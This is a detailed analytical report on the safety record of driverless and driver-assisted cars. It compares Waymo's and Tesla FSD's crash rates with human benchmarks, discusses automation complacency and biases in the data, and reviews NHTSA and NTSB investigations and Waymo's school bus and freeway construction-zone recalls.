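According to these accounts, the Waymo car did not set off any of the three crashes. In San Francisco it was standing still. In Tempe and Dallas, only a full reconstruction could establish whether driving differently could have changed the outcome. All three crashes still belong in the comparison, because the human figures also include crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong.

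The first two happened in the places and period that Waymo's 271.3 million miles cover. At the human rate from the institute's study, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. If they were in only two, the difference is encouraging but just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, because a fleet as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report deaths separately.

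Waymo's category of serious injury or worse includes deaths, so by its own definition the San Francisco and Tempe crashes should be among the three it counts. A fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes will probably have fewer fatal ones too, although a rare fault could kill people without first causing many lesser injuries. Waymo also simulated past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. Like Waymo's other simulations, this one depends on Waymo's model of how other people behave.

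### Can anyone trust the mileage?

Waymo supplies the mileage used in all of these rates, and overstating it would make the cars look safer. Overstatement could explain the whole gap in the institute's study only if the company had driven fewer than 16 million miles while claiming 50 million. California's separate ride counts, which Hubbard reports, would make that hard to hide. Waymo (2025) also publishes its miles by location and the federal identifier of each crash, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

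A company could also fail to report crashes. Cruise did not fully report the 2023 crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and later accepted a consent order from NHTSA. But more than two-thirds of Waymo's reportable crashes would have to be missing to explain the institute's result, and most crashes involve another driver who could tell the police or an insurer. Teoh and colleagues want a federal requirement to report miles by month and place. This would settle the matter and allow a fair comparison with Waymo's rivals.

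Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car, such as when the car brakes and two other vehicles collide, because police records don't list untouched vehicles for human drivers either. This treats both alike, but it would hide any tendency of Waymo's cars to cause crashes among other road users.

### Are the roads easier?

Analysts point out that Waymo's cars keep to city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). However, the evidence suggests those roads are harder than average. Waymo's cars spend much of their time in dense districts with high human crash rates, and 41% of their crashes in the institute's study happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Researchers cannot adjust for this because no one has mileage by time of day for human drivers. Driving in the dark is generally riskier, so the missing adjustment more likely understates Waymo's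 safety than overstates it.

Differences in speed, however, may make Waymo look safer than it is. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% of human crashes, although the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human ones. Serious injuries are less likely on slow streets, whoever is driving. Waymo's adjustment for location should remove much of this effect, but the institute's broader comparison does not.

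The objection is much stronger against extending the results to other conditions. Neither benchmark covers freeways, where KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company had trouble with construction zones. The cities in the data get little snow, and they don't include Dallas, Houston or the other places where Waymo has since started operating. Crash rates also leave out traffic violations that don't lead to a crash.

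Insurers face the problem of new cities when they set prices. In his paper on pricing, Jang estimated how much weight an insurer should give to Waymo's own record in each of four cities, with the rest of the estimate based on the wider average. The weights ranged from 12% to 46%, even with 116 million miles of data, because each city's crash record is still limited. For a city with no record, an insurer has to base the price entirely on experience elsewhere.

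### How much do empty cars explain?

Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved cars with no one inside. No one was hurt in 25 of those, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes of occupied cars. Jang calculated that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often crashes of human-driven and driverless cars cause an injury.

Having no one inside some of the cars reduces injuries when they crash, but most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer crashes. If all 64 crashes had caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars did, 29 would have involved a known or possible injury. Human drivers would have had about 85 such crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's rate would still be 66% lower. Waymo's cars are also in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

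Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are empty, so its cars drive almost two miles for every mile that someone travels. If a Waymo ride replaces a trip in someone's own car, which has no empty miles, the institute's 68% reduction per mile shrinks to about 37% per mile that someone travels, and the reduction in injury crashes falls from 81% to about 62%. Both reductions shrink less if the ride replaces an ordinary taxi, which also drives around empty.

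### Drunk drivers and old cars

Human crash rates include crashes by drivers who were drunk, tired, angry or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues consider it equally legitimate to ask how Waymo compares with a person driving well, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo's simulated tests against an ideal driver address that question but don't produce a crash rate.

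The average human crash rate is the right benchmark for estimating how a city's crashes would change if Waymo's cars replaced a cross-section of its traffic. It is less useful to a careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi. To match Waymo's record in the institute's study, a driver would need a crash rate 68% below the average. Some drivers may well have one that low, particularly if a minority of drivers cause many of the crashes. Comparison with the average may also overstate Waymo's advantage when a ride replaces a sober professional driver, and Waymo says no public figures are detailed enough to compare its cars with taxis or ride-hailing services.

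The age of the cars seems to explain little of Waymo's advantage. Swiss Re's second study included a benchmark for vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. Compared with drivers of those vehicles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, slightly less than the reductions of 88% and 92% compared with all drivers.

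## What supervised driver assistance does to crash rates

A driverless car's crash record measures how well its software drives, but with driver assistance, the record also depends on the person who is supposed to correct the software. Google's engineers expected that person to become less reliable as the software improved, while Tesla argues that a person using the software is safer than a person driving without it. Both could be right at different stages of the software's development.

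### How better software can lead to more crashes

If every error the driver misses causes a crash, the earlier arithmetic about Google's trial becomes a simple model:

crashes per mile = software errors per mile × share of errors the driver misses

Suppose the software makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and the driver misses 0.1% of these errors. The car then crashes once every million miles. An update reduces the errors to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses 2% of them. The car now crashes twice every million miles, even though the software makes a tenth as many errors. The table extends this example with more invented numbers.

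| Software errors | Share the driver misses | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 2% | 2 |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 30% | 3 |
| 1 per million miles | 100% | 1 |
| 1 per 10 million miles | 100% | 0.1 |

If the software makes few enough errors, the car is safe even when the driver is asleep and catches none of them. The danger is greatest when the software is good enough that drivers stop paying attention but still makes errors they need to catch.

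The model leaves out the benefit Tesla claims, which is that software can prevent crashes that a person driving alone would have had. It also leaves out crashes that a person can cause by intervening wrongly, as when a driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake.

### What happens to people's attention

Psychologists call the decline in attention "automation complacency". Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers do a simulated flight task while an automatic system watched the gauges for them. The volunteers missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did well when watching the gauges was their only job, so the problem arose when they had other tasks too.

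Driving studies have found similar behaviour. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 volunteers for a month, half of them in Volvos that could keep themselves in their lane. When using that feature, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely at the end of the month as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

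In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot. The car gave them 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles, and they usually responded within a few seconds. Many of these warnings meant only that the car had not detected a hand on the wheel, so the count is better evidence of how people used the system than of how often they would have missed a hazard.

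Drivers can also fail to prevent a crash while watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested drivers on a closed track in a car that steered and braked reliably for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the test car did not react. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

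That is a miss rate of 28%. If drivers missed that share of all dangerous errors, the software could make at most one such error every 280,000 miles for the driver and software together to have no more than one crash per million miles. Real miss rates are probably lower for most errors, since many develop slowly or are easy to notice. People on a test track may also intervene less because they trust the experimenters to keep them safe.

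But Tesla has evidence that FSD may make driving less tiring, which could leave people more alert when they need to step in. On North American highways, its cabin cameras recorded 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with FSD, 67% fewer than the 1.34 recorded when people drove themselves. However, the detector looks for "fatigued driving patterns", which are harder for a driver to show when the software is steering, and the sample covered only 1.6 million FSD miles. Tesla's European test drivers, who worked for the company, also made a visual check before 92% of right-hand lane changes on FSD and 81% of those they made manually.

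Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* describes an IIHS study in which drivers were more likely to stay engaged if the driver assistance system let them make small steering corrections without switching it off.

The experiments support Google's claim that attention falls, but they don't establish that it falls fast enough to cancel the improvement in the software. To establish that, researchers would have to measure the miss rate as the same system improved, and the only record of that kind is in the crash data.

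### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Trained employees can stop watching the road too. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at just over 40 miles per hour. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, outside a crosswalk.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can only recommend changes, found that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It recognised an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left but waited a second before acting, because Uber had added a delay to prevent braking for false alarms.

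The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. She looked up roughly a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Safety drivers need supervision too. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's failure to guard against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, and its managers rarely checked the cabin video.

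Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, so that it would not interfere with the self-driving system. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on and varied how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

### NHTSA's investigations and the 2023 recall

Some crashes involving Tesla's customers resemble the model's prediction. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit stopped emergency vehicles. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had analysed 467 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. At least 13 of the crashes NHTSA reviewed were fatal and appeared to involve drivers misusing the system in ways Tesla could have foreseen.

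In December 2023 Tesla recalled nearly every car it had sold in the United States to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. The recall's official subject was "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse". NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,031,220 recalled cars, of which 2,007,492, almost 99%, had been repaired by January 2026. The repair was a software update, so most owners did not have to visit a workshop.

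It is less clear whether the repair worked. NHTSA opened a second investigation in 2024 to examine this, after crashes in cars that already had the update. That investigation was still open in May 2026, according to Reuters.

One investigation of FSD, opened in late 2025, concerns 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws, leading to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). NHTSA escalated another in March 2026 to cover 3.2 million cars because FSD may fail to detect when it cannot see well enough or to warn the driver, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*.

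Over the past decade NHTSA has also sent special teams to 46 crashes involving Teslas that were known or suspected to be using driver assistance. More than a dozen of the crashes were fatal. These cases are good evidence of how supervision fails, but because NHTSA picks crashes that look serious or unusual, they cannot show whether Teslas on FSD crash more or less often than other cars.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

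Driver assistance can be on during a crash that the software did not cause. At about 8 p.m. on June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along Rose Hollow Lane in Katy, a street with a 30-mile-per-hour limit that ends at a junction. The car should have turned right there, but it went straight on at more than 70 miles per hour and through the front of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, inside.

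The driver told police he had been using FSD. *NTSB's Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence (2026)*, a preliminary report, confirms that FSD was engaged, but the car's data showed that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding FSD's control of the speed. Fortune (2026) reported that this suggests the software was not to blame. Prosecutors had already charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1, according to Covering Katy.

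The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the Katy crash, and the data do not show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have meant to brake. A driver who has been supervising the car with both feet on the floor may be more likely to make that mistake than one whose foot is already on a pedal, though nobody has shown that this happened in Katy. George McGee was also pressing the accelerator in the crash that led to the Benavides verdict.

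The Katy crash should count as an FSD collision under Tesla's own rule, which includes every crash in which FSD was active at any point in the five seconds before impact, whoever caused it. This is the right way to judge driver assistance because the driver's mistakes are part of how the system performs.

### Tesla's own crash figures

Tesla's headline statistic is the number of miles driven per "major collision", meaning a crash that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as a seat belt tensioner. Tesla calls a crash "minor" if no such device fires but the impact changes the car's speed by at least 5 miles per hour within 150 milliseconds. Sensors in the car record both kinds of crash.

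| Group | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD engaged (July 2026) | 5.5 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features (July 2026) | 2.2 million |
| Teslas driven manually, without those features (February 2026) | 855,000 |
| Tesla's estimate for the average US vehicle (February 2026) | 660,000 |

The July figures come from 凤凰网's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), and the others come from Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. "Active safety features" include automatic emergency braking and blind spot warnings. The Teslas without them are mostly very early cars rather than new ones with the features switched off.

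Teslas on FSD appear to go more than eight times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle, but much of that advantage doesn't come from FSD, because Teslas driven manually go more than three times as far as the average vehicle.

Even that threefold advantage may not be real. Tesla estimates the national average by dividing all the miles Americans drive by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one car needed towing. Many of those crashes do not set off an airbag. When Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher, repeated an earlier Tesla comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, the advantage of Teslas using driver assistance fell from ten times to about three.

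If a similar correction applied to the current numbers, the average vehicle would go about 2 million miles between airbag crashes. Manually driven Teslas, at 2.2 million, would be barely better than average, even though they are about nine years newer than the typical American car. This would be consistent with Koopman's observation in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that insurance losses for Teslas are unremarkable.

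Comparing Teslas using FSD with Teslas driven manually avoids most of these problems, because the same sensors record the crashes in both groups. In this comparison, the rate of major collisions is 60% lower with FSD. The rate of minor collisions is 55% lower, at one per 1.6 million miles with FSD and one per 717,000 miles without it.

### How the choice of road can look like safety

People use FSD disproportionately on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose everyone crashes once per million miles on highways and four times per million miles in cities. A group that does 80% of its driving on highways has 1.6 crashes per million miles, while a group that does half its driving there has 2.5. The first group's crash rate is 36% lower, even though both groups drive equally safely on each type of road.

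Tesla gave European regulators enough detail to correct for this. Its figures cover North America from January to October 2025, when 63% of FSD miles and 46% of manually driven miles were on highways. "Arterials" are main through roads, "urban collectors" are busy streets within towns, and "local access" roads are mostly residential. The rates are major collisions per million miles, and the last row combines the four kinds of road.

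| Road | FSD miles | Major collisions on FSD | FSD rate | Manual rate, with active safety | FSD compared with manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 1,206 million | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterials | 201 million | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collectors | 423 million | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 82 million | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |
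| All | 1,912 million | 382 | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% lower |

If people driving manually had covered FSD's miles on each kind of road, they would have had about 752 major collisions. FSD had 382, which is 49% fewer. Road type therefore explains part of the original 61% gap, but a large difference remains on every kind of road, and there are too many crashes for chance to explain that difference.

The best evidence in Tesla's favour is that the recorded crash rate with FSD is half the rate without it. That figure includes owners who text or doze, so it is hard to reconcile with the idea that complacency has already made FSD much more dangerous than driving without it. The data would have to be heavily biased for the true crash rate with FSD to be higher.

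### What matching the roads leaves out

The results could be biased because drivers choose when to switch FSD on. Tesla acknowledges that it did not adjust for traffic, weather, darkness or difficult situations such as construction zones, and that the results are associations rather than estimates of FSD's effect.

If a fifth of the miles on each kind of road were difficult and had six times the crash rate of the easy ones, people driving manually on both would crash twice as often as they would on easy miles alone. FSD used only on the easy miles would then appear to halve the crash rate, even if it prevented no crashes. Owners do use FSD in some difficult conditions, so selection this extreme is unlikely, but weaker selection could still account for much of the gap.

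The two groups also drive different cars. The FSD figures include only Teslas with the latest computer, which the company began fitting in 2023, while the manual figures include older cars. Koopman suggests that owners who pay for FSD may also be more mature and live in places with better roads.

If FSD gets into trouble and the driver switches it off six seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. This lowers FSD's crash rate and raises the manual-driving rate it is compared with. NHTSA's reporting rule covers crashes in which the system was on at any point in the last 30 seconds, which would catch more of these cases but also some in which FSD played no part. Tesla could show how much the difference matters by publishing its results under both rules.

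Tesla's count can miss the most severe crashes because it relies on each car transmitting its own data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla says it received no data because the car was too badly damaged. This loss affects both groups, so it biases the comparison only if it happens more often on FSD. But it makes the figures a poor guide to deaths, which Tesla does not report separately.

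Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than driving without it. He was writing about Tesla's November 2025 report, which only separated highways from other roads. The more detailed table makes it less likely that FSD is more dangerous, but does not rule it out.

Tesla's data on highway lane changes suggest that very large differences in collision rates can overstate how much safer FSD is. Over seven weeks in late 2025, cars on FSD had eight minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, while manually driven cars had 528 in 106 million. FSD's rate per lane change was 99% lower, a far larger advantage than it had in minor collisions overall. A likely reason is that people also change lanes in emergencies, to swerve around something, while FSD mostly changes lanes when the next lane is clear.

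The European data are still limited. In July 2026 Tesla claimed that FSD was 5.2 times as safe as manual driving in five European Union countries. By autumn, after 102 million kilometres, FSD had been in 12 collisions and the claim had fallen to 4.1 times, according to Webull, citing Reuters. With so few collisions, the true figure could be anywhere from a little over two to about eight, allowing for chance alone. Road type again complicates the July comparison, because FSD drove nearly two-thirds of its distance on highways. The figure for other roads was only 2.8 times.

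### What the federal crash reports add

Outsiders can also draw on the crash reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, and the number of reports has been rising fast. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal crashes in the federal files.

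Motorhead, the pseudonymous Tesla critic, counted the reports in which an airbag had deployed. From January to September 2026 he found 414 on non-highway roads, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. He argues that crashes are growing faster than miles driven and that FSD is getting worse.

The counts cannot establish that without a mileage figure, which the order does not require. FSD's mileage was growing too, from about 14 million miles a day at the start of 2026 to 29 million by late April, according to Electrek. Motorhead also notes that the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in a year. At Tesla's 2025 crash rates, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if FSD drove as well as before.

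Federal crash reports are roughly consistent with Tesla's figure of one airbag crash every 5.5 million miles. If FSD averaged between 14 million and 29 million miles a day from January to September, the 950 airbag crashes in the reports work out to one every 4 million to 8 million miles. The comparison is inexact because the federal reports include Autopilot and use the longer 30-second limit, while Tesla's mileage includes other countries. Still, the reports contain no evidence that Tesla is hiding most of its airbag crashes.

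Four fatal crashes in a month is less alarming given how far Teslas drive on FSD. At 29 million miles a day, FSD would cover about 900 million miles in July, and Americans average around 11 deaths over that distance. The comparison is only weak evidence of safety, because new cars on highways should do better than average whoever is driving. The crash count also depends on Tesla reporting every crash it should, and NHTSA has been investigating why the company apparently failed to report some promptly.

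Tesla withholds the details of individual crashes as confidential business information, so nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can read each FSD crash report to see what happened, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo. In a letter that Senator Markey's office published in June 2026, Markey and Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that no other company regularly withholds these details.

### Emergency braking and continuous steering

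Cars with driver assistance usually also have automatic emergency braking, so a lower crash rate in these cars does not show that both features reduce crashes. Emergency braking acts only when a crash is close and leaves the person driving the rest of the time, which gives them little reason to stop paying attention. Driver assistance, which IIHS calls partial automation, steers and controls speed continuously while the driver supervises.

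There is strong evidence that emergency features reduce crashes. The University of Michigan's transportation institute and General Motors matched about 12 million GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 with more than 700,000 police-reported crashes (UMTRI, 2026). CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports that vehicles with automatic emergency braking had 57% fewer injury crashes and those with lane keeping assistance had 14% fewer. Percentages like these normally apply to the kinds of crash a feature is designed to prevent, such as running into the car in front, rather than to all crashes. GM helped produce the study, but insurance data also show a benefit. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes a study of Mazdas built from 2015 to 2023, in which the benefits grew as the company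 bundled more features together.

Partial automation has done much worse in independent studies. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, compared insurance claims for cars with and without it. IIHS (2024) reports that emergency braking and collision warnings reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 8% in Nissan Rogues and 13% in BMWs and Minis. When cars also had a system that kept them centred in their lane, HLDI could not distinguish any further reduction from chance.

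Jessica Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, then looked for a benefit that HLDI might have missed. She used police reports from 17 states and studied only the types of crash that partial automation could prevent. At first, partial automation seemed to help. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and warnings ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than Rogues with neither, and the reduction was 62% for Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation.

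But the extra benefit was just as large on slow roads, where people seldom use ProPILOT and its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Something else about the cars or their owners must therefore explain at least part of the difference. Cicchino identified headlights as a likely cause, because Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good ones and the difference was largest in the dark. In BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on how often cars left their lane.

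David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That fits the evidence for these two systems. The studies did not show that they prevent crashes, but did not find an increase in crashes either. Lane centring may have an indirect benefit, as HLDI has suggested that it encourages drivers to use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a longer distance from the car ahead.

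The results apply only partly to FSD. The Nissans and BMWs dated from 2013 to 2019, and their systems could not stop at a red light or turn at a junction. FSD can prevent kinds of crash that those systems could not, but it can also cause new kinds, such as crashes from running a red light.

The method would suit FSD well, however. HLDI compares cars over all their driving, whether the system is on or off, so owners cannot distort the result by saving FSD for easy miles. But the miles driven without FSD dilute any effect. Cars with FSD use it for about 3,400 miles a year, perhaps a third of their driving. If FSD halved major collisions on those miles, which are easier than average, the cars should have around an eighth fewer major collisions in total. HLDI has detected effects of that size in other cars, but to compare Teslas it would need to know which owners subscribe to FSD.

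## Failures seen after Waymo removed the driver

Crash rates leave out traffic violations that don't cause a collision. Since the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars have passed stopped school buses, driven into closed freeway lanes and blocked an ambulance, nearly always without a collision. These cases matter to the critics' charge of avoidable risk because in many of them a person at the wheel would probably have stopped the car.

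### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and drove past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

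The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars by late November. In one, a Waymo car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that Atlanta's public schools recorded six.

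Waymo traced the fault to one of its own software updates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed that December, explains that the cars are designed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. This design had not caused the fault until a release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

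A safety driver would probably have prevented most of these violations. The car usually slowed or stopped first, which would have given a trained employee time to hold the brake.

Waymo's first known case occurred on September 22, within days of the release reaching most of the fleet. Its engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and November 17. They finished the repair eight weeks after the first known case, and the fleet drove about 16 million miles in that time. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for the fault and no collisions.

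### The violations that followed the repair

The Austin school district complained that five of the 19 violations came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo tried to reassure it, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that cannot explain a video from December 1, two weeks after Waymo finished updating its cars. The video shows a Waymo car passing a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's description in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

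The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were going to and from school. On November 24, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to do so. When it announced the recall on December 5, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). By late January the district had counted 23 violations (Education Week, 2026).

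One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote assistance employee's mistake. On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, does not explain the mistake.

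In this case the software had done the right thing until a person wrongly answered "no", which sent the car past a bus that was loading children. Someone in the driver's seat would have had a direct view of the lights and the children, and no reason to hurry. Waymo could also have made the system more cautious about accepting a "no", since a wrong "yes" would have delayed the empty car by only a minute or so.

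Human drivers in five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus illegally that morning. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report includes no figures, so it's unclear whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers.

The NTSB began investigating another violation in Austin after a Waymo car passed a bus on March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" covering 2,895 Waymo cars to review whether a recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the repair.

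Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and police do not cite every violation. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate incident rates before and after the software fix. The query could lead to a wider recall, but NHTSA has not concluded that the fix was inadequate. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take one to two years.

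### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's cars began driving into construction zones about five months after they started carrying some riders on freeways. The April and May cases in this table come from Quartz (2026), and the November cases come from Potter.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cases | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 | Failed to respond correctly to a construction closure |
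| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 | Failed to respond correctly to construction closures |
| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Bypassed traffic cones and drove through lanes where construction was under way |
| November 5 | Highway 101 near Burlingame | 3 | Entered an active closure |
| November 6 | Interstate 280 in San Francisco | 1 | Tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic |

Waymo says the California cases caused no collisions or injuries. The danger was to construction workers, who may be on foot in a lane they believe is closed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo acknowledged that its cars could enter these zones and drive through them "at speed". It said a car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or might put too much weight on avoiding another freeway hazard. The second problem resembles the school bus fault, in which the sensible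 aim of clearing the way for a bus overrode a more important one.

In May, Waymo stopped driving on freeways in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami to improve its software (SFist, 2026). Its Safety Board approved a recall on June 8. Freeway rides began to return in late July (Holt, 2026).

The problem recurred after the repair, in the Highway 101 cases on November 5. The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were running a "traffic break" on Interstate 280, in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass them, and video showed an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down.

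The California DMV's freeway ban of November 11 covers both Waymo's commercial permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. A spokesperson told KQED that the new incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

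Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every market the same day, as ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported. The California ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem, including how its cars respond to emergency vehicles. Neither Waymo nor the DMV had announced a return by early December.

A safety driver would very probably have prevented these incidents, since cones and patrol cars are meant to be obvious to human drivers. Waymo has continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel, which suggests that it also thinks they make testing safer.

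The repair may still have made the fault rarer. Thirteen cases occurred in just over five weeks before the May pause, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) gives the same number for April and May. Only three construction-zone cases became public in the 14 weeks after rides began to return. But the cases came in clusters, and without freeway mileage for the two periods, nobody outside Waymo can calculate how much the rate fell.

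### Flooded roads

Waymo has also recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026). Waymo did not yet have a full repair. As a temporary measure, it updated its maps and tightened limits on driving in bad weather, and every car had these changes by April 20, according to NHTSA.

The temporary measure was not enough, and about a month later Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. A safety driver could have turned back, although people also misjudge how deep floodwater is.

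### How one repair reaches every car, and why it can fail

Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can send a software fix to every car without asking anyone to visit a workshop. The school bus update took 12 days to reach them all.

The whole fleet can share a fault. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it, and Waymo recalled the software. The seven cars in the May construction zone and the three in the November one are further examples of what Koopman and Widen call a common cause failure.

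A repair that reaches every car can still fail because it usually removes only one of a mistake's possible causes. Waymo changed its software so that a car would no longer drive away from a stopped school bus to avoid blocking it. This change could not prevent the violation on January 12, when the car drove away because a remote worker gave it the wrong answer.

Repairs can also have side effects because the software has to balance many aims. An update unrelated to school buses caused the school bus fault, and a change that makes the car more likely to wait in one situation might make it block traffic in another.

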